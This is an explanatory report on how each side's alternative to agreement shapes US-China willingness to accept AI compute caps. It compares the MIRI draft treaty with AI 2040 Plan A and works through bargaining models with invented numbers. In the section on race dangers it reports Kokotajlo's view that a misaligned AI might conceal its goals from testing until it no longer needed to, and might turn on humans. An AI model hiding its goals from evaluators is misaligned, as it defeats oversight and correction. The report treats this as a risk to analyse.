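# How negotiating alternatives shape willingness to accept limits on AI compute

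## What an alternative to agreement is, and what limits on AI compute would require

Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computing power a developer may use to train one model, or on how much a country may hold. A pause goes further and halts the advance of AI capabilities altogether, for a stated period or until some condition is met. The most detailed proposals for both centre on the United States, which has the most capable AI, and China, its closest rival.

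A government has to judge a proposal to limit AI compute by comparing its terms with what it expects to happen without an agreement. Suppose the proposal would stop the training of larger models for ten years. That would be a huge sacrifice if officials in Washington expect American companies to reach far more powerful AI first and keep control of it. It would seem a small one if they expect both countries to rush into building systems that nobody can control. Officials in Beijing will make their own comparison and may well reach a different conclusion about the same proposal.

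### Best alternative, reservation value and surplus

Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes*, introduced the term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, for the best a party can get if talks fail. This report shortens it to "best alternative".

Anna wants to sell her car, and a dealer has offered her $6,000. The car is worth $9,000 to Ben, but he can buy an equivalent one across town for $7,500. If they fail to agree, Anna's best alternative is to take the dealer's $6,000, and Ben's is to buy the other car, which leaves him $1,500 better off ($9,000 less $7,500). These alternatives set each party's reservation value, which is the worst terms that party would accept. Anna won't sell for less than $6,000, and Ben won't pay more than $7,500.

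The surplus is the total value of an agreement minus the sum of the best alternatives. If Anna sells to Ben, she gets the price and he gets $9,000 minus the price, so the agreement is worth $9,000 in total at any price. Their alternatives add up to $7,500, so the surplus is $1,500, and any price between $6,000 and $7,500 leaves both of them better off. If the dealer then raises the offer to $7,800, with nothing else changed, the alternatives add up to $9,300, the surplus is minus $300, and no price will satisfy both of them.

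Governments are in a more complicated position than Anna and Ben. The dealer's offer stands whatever Ben does, but what the United States gets without a deal depends on what China does without one (formal bargaining models account for this directly). The value of continuing to race is also a forecast rather than a written offer, so two officials in the same ministry can read the same draft treaty and disagree about whether it beats having no treaty. And a treaty has many terms rather than a single price, such as how high the cap is, how long it lasts and who inspects whom. A government's reservation value is the worst package of these terms that it would still sign.

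A limit can therefore become acceptable without any change to its terms, if going without an agreement comes to look worse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count on something like this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to agree to a halt, but they think the political will would appear if leaders understood the danger.

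### Why the proposals limit compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computation goes into them. They settle on computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Developers do know in advance roughly how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run will take, and growth in that number has been the main driver of recent advances.

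Chips also suit inspection because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, in buildings that draw a great deal of power. The standard unit of computing capacity is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with the capacity of 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

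Few companies can design or make AI chips. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives Nvidia and Huawei as examples of designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples of manufacturers. The finished chips are also concentrated in few places. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic.

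A cap that one side can secretly break is worth much less to the other, which makes having no deal more attractive by comparison. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues more generally that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

Limits on compute weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. They would leave clusters of up to about 16 H100s unmonitored, but after three years at that rate, a little over half of one H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. A lasting compute cap therefore requires a decision about how to treat algorithmic research, and the two most detailed proposals disagree on this.

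### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and published their draft treaty in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The limits on training are these:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
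| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. The proposal sets the maximum this low to leave a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

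The hardware rules support the training rules. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of its clusters, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold is 16 because, on favourable assumptions, that many H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone using hidden chips to cheat could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

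The MIRI proposal would outlaw research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to catch. It would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the council's technical staff. States that did not join would face export controls, and anyone who tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, active disruption.

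### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that became known in 2025 for its scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up its central recommendation as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the two governments act and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, went through the terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which also gives the team's estimate of a 5 to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

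*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario that starts with each country declaring its compute and the whole world temporarily halting the training of new models, while existing ones keep running. After a long negotiation, training resumes under joint rules. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the two sides jointly control the supply of new chips, search for existing ones, and give each other's auditors access to data centres. He reports that the authors expect the search to locate 98.5% of the total. He estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years from ready.

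The main limit in Plan A is a ceiling on AI capability, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when it allows AI about as good as the best human experts, and hold it there until around 2040 while those systems work on how to make stronger ones safe. If that problem is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Plan A also sets numerical limits on compute, but they work differently from MIRI's. The countries hold economic growth to one doubling a year by trading compute allowances. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, lists worldwide caps on the compute used to run models for customers, which are higher when customers have less privacy: 100,000 H100-equivalents where the provider keeps no data, 100 million where that protection is only probabilistic, and 100 billion where there is none.

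So Plan A is hardly a cap on compute in the ordinary sense. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from the plan's supplements that the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A also takes the opposite approach to MIRI's on research. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use.

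Under a proposal called mutually assured compute destruction, each country would build its new data centres where its rival can easily reach them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular "continue" signals from the other side. These measures are meant to keep the new hardware from fuelling a faster race if the deal collapses.

The two plans also differ in what happens when the governments disagree later. Under the MIRI draft, the restrictions stay as they are unless a proposed change wins consensus. Plan A has no such fallback. In its own example, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in 2031, and the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until they settle on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments will hesitate to sign if an unresolved dispute could end with each wrecking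 a large part of the other's economy. Kokotajlo's team replied that muddling through with full information would still be a large improvement on the present. That may be true, but each serious dispute under Plan A would be a new negotiation, with its own best alternatives to agreement.

### What each government gives up and keeps

The biggest thing the United States would give up is its lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge their agreement would cede. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also list losses to industry and financial markets, useful AI that would not get built, and sensitive information that could leak through inspections. Under Plan A, the United States would also give up the trade secrets of its AI companies, because their training methods would become public, and the safety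 of any data centre built in Mongolia.

By agreeing to limits, China would give up its chance to overtake and a good deal of control over its AI. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a commentary on Plan A, argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that is wholly theirs. The agreement on offer would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and loosen the Communist Party's grip on a technology it considers essential to the regime's security. These drawbacks don't depend on who is ahead, so an analysis that treats China only as the country losing a race can easily miss them.

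Both governments would keep much of what they have now. Under the MIRI draft, existing models stay in use, large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars can keep improving. Each government can still use its own intelligence agencies to monitor compliance, and each has a veto on the council. Under Plan A, companies keep training and selling new models below the ceiling, and each country regulates its own firms.

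### Freezing a lead or erasing it

Equally strict caps can leave the United States and China in very different positions. Plan A assumes that before a deal the United States holds 80% of the world's AI compute and China 8%. If both countries switched off half their chips, the ratio would stay at ten to one, preserving the US lead. If both were instead capped at China's current level, the United States would give up nine-tenths of its compute and China none.

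The MIRI agreement sets identical limits on new training for both countries, but its chip rules require declaration and monitoring, not equal holdings. The country with the better models at signing may keep running them, and the other may not train past 10²⁴ FLOP to match them. This formally preserves the lead, but the paper still counts it as lost, presumably because most of its value lay in what it would have led to.

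Plan A brings American and Chinese compute closer to parity while both grow. According to Forethought, the American share of compute falls to 35% by 2040 and the Chinese share rises to 20%. But total compute grows about ten-thousandfold, so American compute is about 4,000 times larger than before the deal, and Chinese compute about 25,000 times larger. An American official who cares about wealth would be very pleased with this, but one who cares about rank would see a ten-to-one advantage shrink to less than two to one, in addition to the algorithms being published. Alexander likewise observes that an enforced tie favours China, since it is currently behind. Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A overall, would like variants that do more to preserve the present balance.

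The plan has a partial answer for the Americans. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, describes "cold storage" reserves of compute, which the two countries would hold in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. If the agreement collapsed and both sides destroyed everything else, the reserves would restore the old ratio of chips but not the old gap in knowledge, because Chinese companies would have had years to study American training methods. Davidson thinks they would most likely have caught up in chip technology too.

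## How bargaining models connect alternatives to agreement

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of bargaining to work out whether two parties can agree, and on what terms, given each party's alternatives to a deal. The models give different answers, and running the same example through each is the easiest way to see why. All the numbers in the example are invented, because nobody has measured what control of advanced AI is worth or how likely the United States is to get it before China does.

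### A race with numbers

Two countries, a leader and a follower, are racing to develop advanced AI. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. There is a 0.2 chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning and the follower has a 0.3 chance. Racing also costs each country 5.

The value of racing for each country is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times its chance of winning, times the prize, minus the cost:

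- Leader: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 51
- Follower: 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 19

Suppose the two countries could agree on a compute cap worth 95 in total. It is worth less than 100 because inspections cost money and some useful AI never gets built. The countries' best alternatives add up to 70, so the surplus is 25. Avoiding the catastrophe adds 20, saving the costs of the race adds 10, and the inspections and forgone AI subtract 5.

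The leader will refuse anything below 51 and the follower anything below 19. Since the two shares must add up to 95, the leader's share can be anywhere from 51 to 76.

The example is simpler than a real negotiation would be. It gives a catastrophe a value of zero, when a catastrophe might be far worse than losing the race. It also ignores the technological gap between the two countries, which the researchers Stafford and Trager make central to their model.

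### Nash's division of the surplus

The range from 51 to 76 is wide, and each country wants the end that favours it. For years economists thought the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that theory did not explain. The mathematician John Nash broke with this view in 1950. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, that each can accurately compare its desires for various things, and that they are equally skilled at bargaining (quoted in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989).

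Nash's solution starts from the disagreement point, meaning the payoffs the parties receive if they never agree. Take what each party gains over its disagreement payoff, multiply the two gains together, and choose the division that makes the product as large as possible. If the leader gets x, the follower gets 95 − x, and the product is

(x − 51) × (95 − x − 19) = (x − 51) × (76 − x)

The product of the two sides' gains is 84 at x = 55, 144 at x = 60 and 114 at x = 70. It is highest at x = 63.5, where each side gains 12.5 and the product is about 156. The leader therefore gets 63.5 and the follower gets 31.5, which is each side's alternative plus half the surplus.

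As a formula, the leader's payoff is (95 + 51 − 19) / 2. The terms depend on the difference between the two alternatives, so a country can improve its terms as much by worsening its rival's alternative as by improving its own. Whether a deal exists depends on the sum of the two alternatives.

Binmore and colleagues explain that the outcome in Nash's theory depends on how each party feels about gambles between an agreement and the disagreement point. The example assumes that both governments would be indifferent between a certain 50 and a coin toss for 100. A government that preferred the certain 50 because it feared failure would settle for less than an even share of the surplus.

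### Two ways for an alternative to improve

Suppose a breakthrough by the leader's companies raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8. Its alternative rises to 59, and the follower's falls to 11. They still add up to 70, so the surplus is still 25. Nash's solution now gives the leader 71.5 and the follower 23.5. The leader is still willing to deal, but it now needs at least 59, so it would reject an offer of 55 that it would have accepted before the breakthrough.

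The total stays the same because the leader's extra chance of winning comes entirely out of the follower's. Now suppose the leader finds that racing would also produce commercial products worth 10, which a cap would rule out. The leader's alternative rises from 51 to 61, the follower's stays at 19, and the surplus shrinks to 15. Nash's solution then gives the leader 68.5 and the follower 26.5. If the products were worth more than 25, no cap worth 95 could satisfy both countries. This is what happened to Anna and Ben when the dealer raised the offer for her car.

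Most real changes mix the two. A new data centre raises a country's chance of winning and lowers its rival's, but it also serves customers who would never have paid the rival. When judging whether a development has made a limit harder to agree on, how much of one side's gain came from the other matters at least as much as whether that side grew stronger.

### Equal caps and proportional caps

An equal cap sounds fair and is easy to describe, but it would fail here if it divided the value equally, even though there is a surplus of 25 to share. Each country would get 47.5. The follower would gladly accept, since that is far more than 19. The leader would refuse, because it expects 51 from racing, which is 3.5 more than it would get under the cap.

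A cap that kept the countries' shares at 70:30 would give the leader 66.5 and the follower 28.5. Each would get more than it would from racing, so both could accept the cap. The same is true of any division that gives the leader between 54% and 80% of the total.

That upper limit matters for proposals that freeze the present balance. If value were exactly proportional to chips, freezing Plan A's starting ratio of ten to one would give the leader about 86 and the follower less than 9, and the follower would rather race. The plan's 2040 shares of 35% and 20% would give them about 60 and 35, which is well inside the range and close to Nash's division. This fit is partly luck, since the example's numbers are made up, but the example illustrates that a follower can reject a frozen lead for the same reason a leader rejects parity, which is that it would do better by racing.

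Governments can also make an equal cap acceptable by adding something else to the deal. The follower could offer trade concessions worth 10 to the leader, which would leave the leader with 57.5 and the follower with 37.5. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that many international disputes are indivisible, because states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another. He notes that princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. He concedes that domestic politics often rules such bargains out. Congress, for example, would probably object to a treaty that accepted Chinese parity in AI in exchange for better terms on soybeans.

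Ideas of fairness can prevent a deal that both sides ought to prefer. Suppose the leader sincerely thinks a fair cap reflects existing strength, and the follower sincerely thinks a fair cap treats sovereign states alike. The follower might then turn down 28.5 and accept 19. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that this needn't be foolish, because a party known to refuse unfair offers is harder to exploit. The article is mainly about bargaining between AI systems, but its evidence comes from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42 to 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%. People evidently learn different standards for an acceptable offer, and two governments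 could too.

### What happens when a party can walk away

Nash's theory doesn't describe how the parties bargain. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modeled this process as two parties taking turns making offers until one accepts. Each rejection delays agreement, and both parties would rather have their share sooner. There is no limit on the number of offers, and if they never agree they get nothing.

Suppose there is 95 to divide and each round of delay makes any share worth a tenth less. The leader makes the first offer, and if the follower refuses, the follower proposes in the next round. Suppose also that whoever proposes can get 50. Getting 50 in the next round is worth 45 to the follower now, so it will accept 45 but nothing less. The leader therefore offers 45 and keeps 50, which matches the amount we assumed a proposer could get. Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible outcome when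 neither side believes threats that the other would have no interest in carrying out. The two sides agree on the first offer because both can foresee where further haggling would lead.

The advantage of making the first offer disappears as the rounds get shorter, and two equally patient parties end up with 47.5 each. If one party is more patient, it gets a larger share. For example, if each year of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10% for the follower but only 5% for the leader, the leader would get two-thirds of the total, or about 63.

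Alternatives enter the model when a party can take an outside option, which is whatever it gets by abandoning the talks for good. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected Nash's theory to models of alternating offers and is the usual source for the outside-option principle. Under this principle, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying and bargaining. In that case, the party gets the value of the option and no more.

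If racing is the outside option, the follower would get 19 by leaving, far less than the 47.5 it can expect from bargaining, so its threat to leave is not credible. The leader would get 51 by leaving, which is more than 47.5, so the follower has to raise its offer to 51 and keeps the remaining 44. Nash's solution would give the leader half the surplus on top of the 51, but here the follower has no reason to add it, because 51 is already enough to keep the leader from leaving.

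The two rules give quite different terms as the leader's chance of winning changes:

| Leader's chance of winning | Alternatives (leader, follower) | Nash's solution, racing as disagreement point | Racing as outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 43, 27 | 55.5, 39.5 | 47.5, 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 51, 19 | 63.5, 31.5 | 51, 44 |
| 0.8 | 59, 11 | 71.5, 23.5 | 59, 36 |

The surplus is 25 in every row. Under Nash's solution, each increase in the leader's chance of winning improves its terms. Under the outside-option principle, the predicted result is an equal cap until that chance passes about 0.66, so the leader gains nothing from a smaller advantage.

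The principle depends on the rule that a party can leave only after hearing and rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, several outcomes are possible, and in some of them a "final offer" works as a threat. They also found it worrying that a somewhat different model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten led to strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

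### Bargaining while the race continues

The choice between these rules is worth 12.5 to the leader in the example, so it matters which one fits talks about AI. Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail: a party can walk out, an outside event can end the talks, or the talks can continue forever without agreement. Nash's solution should use the payoffs the parties would receive if both refused to compromise. When a union and an employer bargain during a strike, for instance, the relevant payoffs depend on how well each side gets by while the strike lasts.

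If American and Chinese companies keep training larger models during negotiations, a country that refuses to agree will be racing whether it stays at the table or walks out. Racing is then the disagreement point, and Nash's division of 63.5 and 31.5 is the better prediction.

The race could also end during the talks, because one country wins or a catastrophe occurs. Where this danger is the main reason to settle, the countries split the surplus evenly in the models. Where the main reason is the countries' impatience, the more patient one gets a larger share. A leader twice as patient as the follower would take two-thirds of the surplus of 25 and finish with about 68.

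Plan A would change the setting by halting training before the long negotiation. Refusing to compromise would then prolong the halt, while leaving the talks would restart the race, so racing would be an outside option. If an endless halt had no value to either country, agreeing to stop before the talks would reduce the leader's payoff from 63.5 to 51.

The halt would probably favor the leader, because existing models would keep running and the leader's are better. Suppose an endless halt were worth 30 to the leader and 15 to the follower. With those payoffs, Nash's solution gives the leader 55 and the follower 40. Each gets more than it would from racing, so the outside options no longer affect the split. A government deciding whether to stop training during negotiations should therefore ask which country would be more comfortable if the talks went on for years.

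All of this applies to two parties. Binmore and colleagues use an example by Avner Shaked to show that Rubinstein's result does not hold with three, where any division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. If a third government had a real veto over a compute cap, the models would be much less useful for predicting the terms. MIRI's two-country council avoids this problem at first.

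### Testing the models in a laboratory

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two rules against each other in *An outside option experiment*. Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide £7, and each round of delay shrank the sum by a tenth. One player in each pair could leave after refusing an offer and take a fixed amount of £0, £2 or £4, depending on the version of the game.

If people treat an outside option as a disagreement point and split what is left equally, the player who has it should get £3.50 when it is worth nothing, £4.50 when it is worth £2 and £5.50 when it is worth £4. The outside-option principle predicts roughly half the money in the first two cases and about £4 in the third, and it fit the results better. Agreements clustered around an equal split when the option was worth nothing or £2, so having £2 to fall back on hardly helped. When the option was worth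 £4, agreements moved towards £4 and stayed well short of £5.50.

Many people would choose the equal split simply because it seems fair, so we can't tell from the first two versions whether players were reasoning strategically or acting out of a sense of fairness. The £4 version is more informative because players abandoned the equal split.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993) ran a broader experiment, reported in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, that varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the game would suddenly end, and who went first. The results largely refuted the theoretical predictions, and the players often failed to collect all the money available. Those without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the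 game when the theory predicted a large difference.

Other bargaining experiments have also often found that people respond to changes in their alternatives by less than the models predict, and that they are strongly drawn to equal division. Governments dividing control of a technology won't necessarily behave like students dividing a few pounds. But if the preference for equality carries over at all, it makes a compute cap harder to agree on. A follower with a poor alternative would hold out for something near parity, which in the example is a division the leader can't accept.

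### When each side overrates its chances

Everything so far assumes that both countries know the true odds. Fearon asked why states ever fight when a settlement could spare them the cost of war. In his example, two states can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state (half of $100, less $20), so both do better under any division that gives each more than $30.

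No settlement is possible if both sides are sure they would win, a situation usually called mutual optimism. Each side then values fighting at $80, and $100 can't be split to give both that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and Fearon's arithmetic shows how such a disagreement can lead to war.

The same thing can happen in the AI race. Suppose the leader believes that its chance of winning is 0.8, and the follower believes that its own chance is 0.55. They can't both be right, because the two chances add up to more than 1. The leader values racing at 59, and the follower values it at 0.8 × 0.55 × 100 − 5 = 39. Together they expect 98 from racing, but the cap is worth only 95, so no division will satisfy both, even though the true combined value of racing is only 70.

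It takes a lot of optimism to rule out every acceptable deal: with a surplus of 25, the two sides' estimates of their own chances can add up to about 1.31 before none remains. Milder optimism still makes agreement harder. If the leader put its chance at 0.75 and the follower put its own at 0.45, the perceived surplus would be 9, and the range of caps both would accept would be much narrower.

Fearon points out that disagreement alone doesn't explain much, because the two governments could share what they know. Rational governments know that only one set of odds can be right, so they should want to find out why their estimates differ. But each has a reason to lie, which stops them from finding out. If the follower could persuade the leader that the leader's chance was 0.6 instead of 0.7, Nash's solution would give the follower 39.5 instead of 31.5. The leader would gain just as much by persuading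 the follower that the chance was 0.8. Since both know this, neither can believe even the other's honest claims.

Judging a rival's strength is harder with AI than with tanks or aircraft. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, points out that satellites and public records give a fair idea of a rival's data centres. They don't reveal which algorithms are running there or what unreleased models can do, and the uncertainty grows as companies keep their best models in-house for longer. A country can parade its tanks without weakening them, but if it settled the question about its AI by showing its rival everything, it would give away what made it strong.

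Spying would help, as the essay observes, and so would the inspections that a compute cap requires, but most of those inspections would begin only after the countries had agreed. The essay also warns that better information could backfire if it showed a government that its rival was further ahead than the government had feared. In the bargaining models, however, such news can make a deal possible. A follower that learned its chance of winning the race was 0.2 instead of 0.55 would value racing at 11 instead of 39, and would start to see a division it had rejected as generous.

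Fearon's other explanation for war is that states can't always credibly promise to keep a bargain once power has shifted. This problem is a separate obstacle to limits on AI.

### Why a lasting agreement can take longer to reach

Political scientists had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other far into the future, because a state that cheats can then expect years of retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and that the prospect of a long future makes this choice harder.

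He models this in two phases. In the bargaining phase, two states choose between two possible agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each favours a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Once one concedes, the enforcement phase begins, and each can try to cheat. An agreement is easier to enforce when violations are detected quickly, when cheating brings little gain, when returning to no agreement would hurt, and when both states care a lot about the future.

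A state that cares more about the future also values better terms more, because it gives more weight to the later years in which it will benefit from them. And it loses less by waiting, since an agreement next year is nearly as good to it as one today. Both effects encourage it to hold out.

In Fearon's numerical example, the better agreement is worth 1 more a year than the worse one, and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay in the slowest of the model's possible outcomes is one year, with a 63% chance of agreement within that year. At a 5% discount rate, his formula gives an average delay of two years and a 39% chance of agreement in the first year.

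A state can also delay to show that it has a good alternative to agreement. In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses by going without an agreement. States with good alternatives hold out longer, which eventually convinces their rivals, because a state with a poor alternative would lose too much by waiting that long. Stalling may therefore reveal private information that a government can't credibly state, but it adds months of racing.

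Fearon's own example is the arms race of the 1950s. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out. The Eisenhower administration considered the arms race expensive, but it thought the Soviet Union would have to concede first. An American official who expects export controls to weaken China's position over time might reason in a similar way about AI.

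Applying the model to a compute cap requires caution for two reasons. The model's states can choose between only two agreements, while real negotiators can compromise between them, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay when they can. States may also lose much more by waiting in an AI race. If either country could win, or a catastrophe could happen, before the talks finish, an agreement next year is worth much less than one this year. That risk works like impatience and should push both governments to settle sooner, provided they believe in it.

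In the model, the length of a limit affects both how hard governments bargain over it and how easily it can be enforced. Scher and colleagues think their proposed halt might continue for decades. Any disadvantage a government accepted at the start could last as long, so it would have strong reason to contest each threshold and exemption. A two-year pause would leave less to contest. Fearon finds that states settle faster on average when the benefits of cooperation will be short-lived, because haggling would use up much of those benefits. However, a short pause is harder to enforce, since a government tempted to cheat near the end has little future cooperation left to lose.

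## The view that a dangerous race is a poor alternative for both sides

In the shared example, a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and removing that danger is the largest single gain from a compute cap. MIRI's governance team and the AI Futures Project think the real danger is high enough to make racing a poor alternative for both the United States and China. On this view, both governments should want limits, whichever is ahead.

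### Why both sides would lose

Racing leaves less time to make AI safe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so testing might not reveal the problem. He expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart training with a different design. A company a few months ahead of its rival will be reluctant to do that. He thinks that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on humans.

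A race could also end in war. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a government to strike first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. A state that believed this and saw itself losing would have a strong reason to attack before the race was over.

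Moderate risks from a race add up. If a race carries a 15% chance of losing control of AI, and a 12% chance of a ruinous war if control is kept, the chance of one or the other is about 25%.

A loss of control in either country would also endanger the other. Kokotajlo contrasts this risk with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident and destroy their owner. He adds that a president can't easily use warheads to become a dictator, while superintelligence would be very useful in a struggle for power at home. Many Americans might therefore have reason to fear the United States winning the race.

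Winning may also bring less than advocates of racing expect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. In the shared example, if the prize were worth 90 instead of 100 and the cap were still worth 95, the leader would value racing at about 45. It would then accept an equal share of the cap, 47.5, even with the risk still at 20%.

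### How much danger is enough

With the prize back at 100, the leader refuses an equal cap when the risk is 20%. At 25%, racing is worth 0.75 × 70 − 5 = 47.5 to the leader, the same as its share under the cap. Above 25%, the leader prefers the cap. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 34%. The follower never expects more than 25 from racing, so it would accept an equal cap at any level of risk.

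These thresholds treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. They fall quickly if a catastrophe is worth −100, which makes it as bad as winning is good, or −900, which makes it nine times as bad:

| Leader's chance of winning | Threshold if catastrophe is worth 0 | If it is worth −100 | If it is worth −900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 34.4% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
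| 0.9 | 41.7% | 19.7% | 3.8% |

Most published estimates of the danger fall in the range where it could affect a leader's choice between racing and accepting a cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10 to 25%. At Bengio's figure, a leader with a 70% chance of winning would still race if it considered defeat as bad as catastrophe, but would accept an equal cap if it considered catastrophe much worse. Scher and colleagues regard even 10% as unacceptable, pointing out that nuclear regulators and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

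An agreement would leave some danger in place, which raises the thresholds again. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview. If the cap in the example carried that risk, an equal share would be worth about 40, and the leader would refuse it until the risk from racing reached 35%. Kokotajlo puts the danger well above 35%, but an official who put the risk of racing at 20% would think the deal removed only a quarter of it.

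Each government acts on the danger it perceives, so if the two disagree, the one that perceives more danger settles for less. Suppose the leader puts the risk at 10% and the follower puts it at 40%. The leader then values racing at 58 and the follower values it at 13. Nash's solution gives the leader 70 and the follower 25, compared with 63.5 and 31.5 when both put the risk at 20%.

Fear changes the terms even when both sides share it equally. If both raise their estimates of the risk from 20% to 40%, the leader's alternative falls by 14 and the follower's by 6, because the leader had more to lose. Nash's solution then gives the leader 59.5. Each government therefore has a reason to hide its own fear and encourage the other's, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they believe.

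### Whether fear is enough to stop a race

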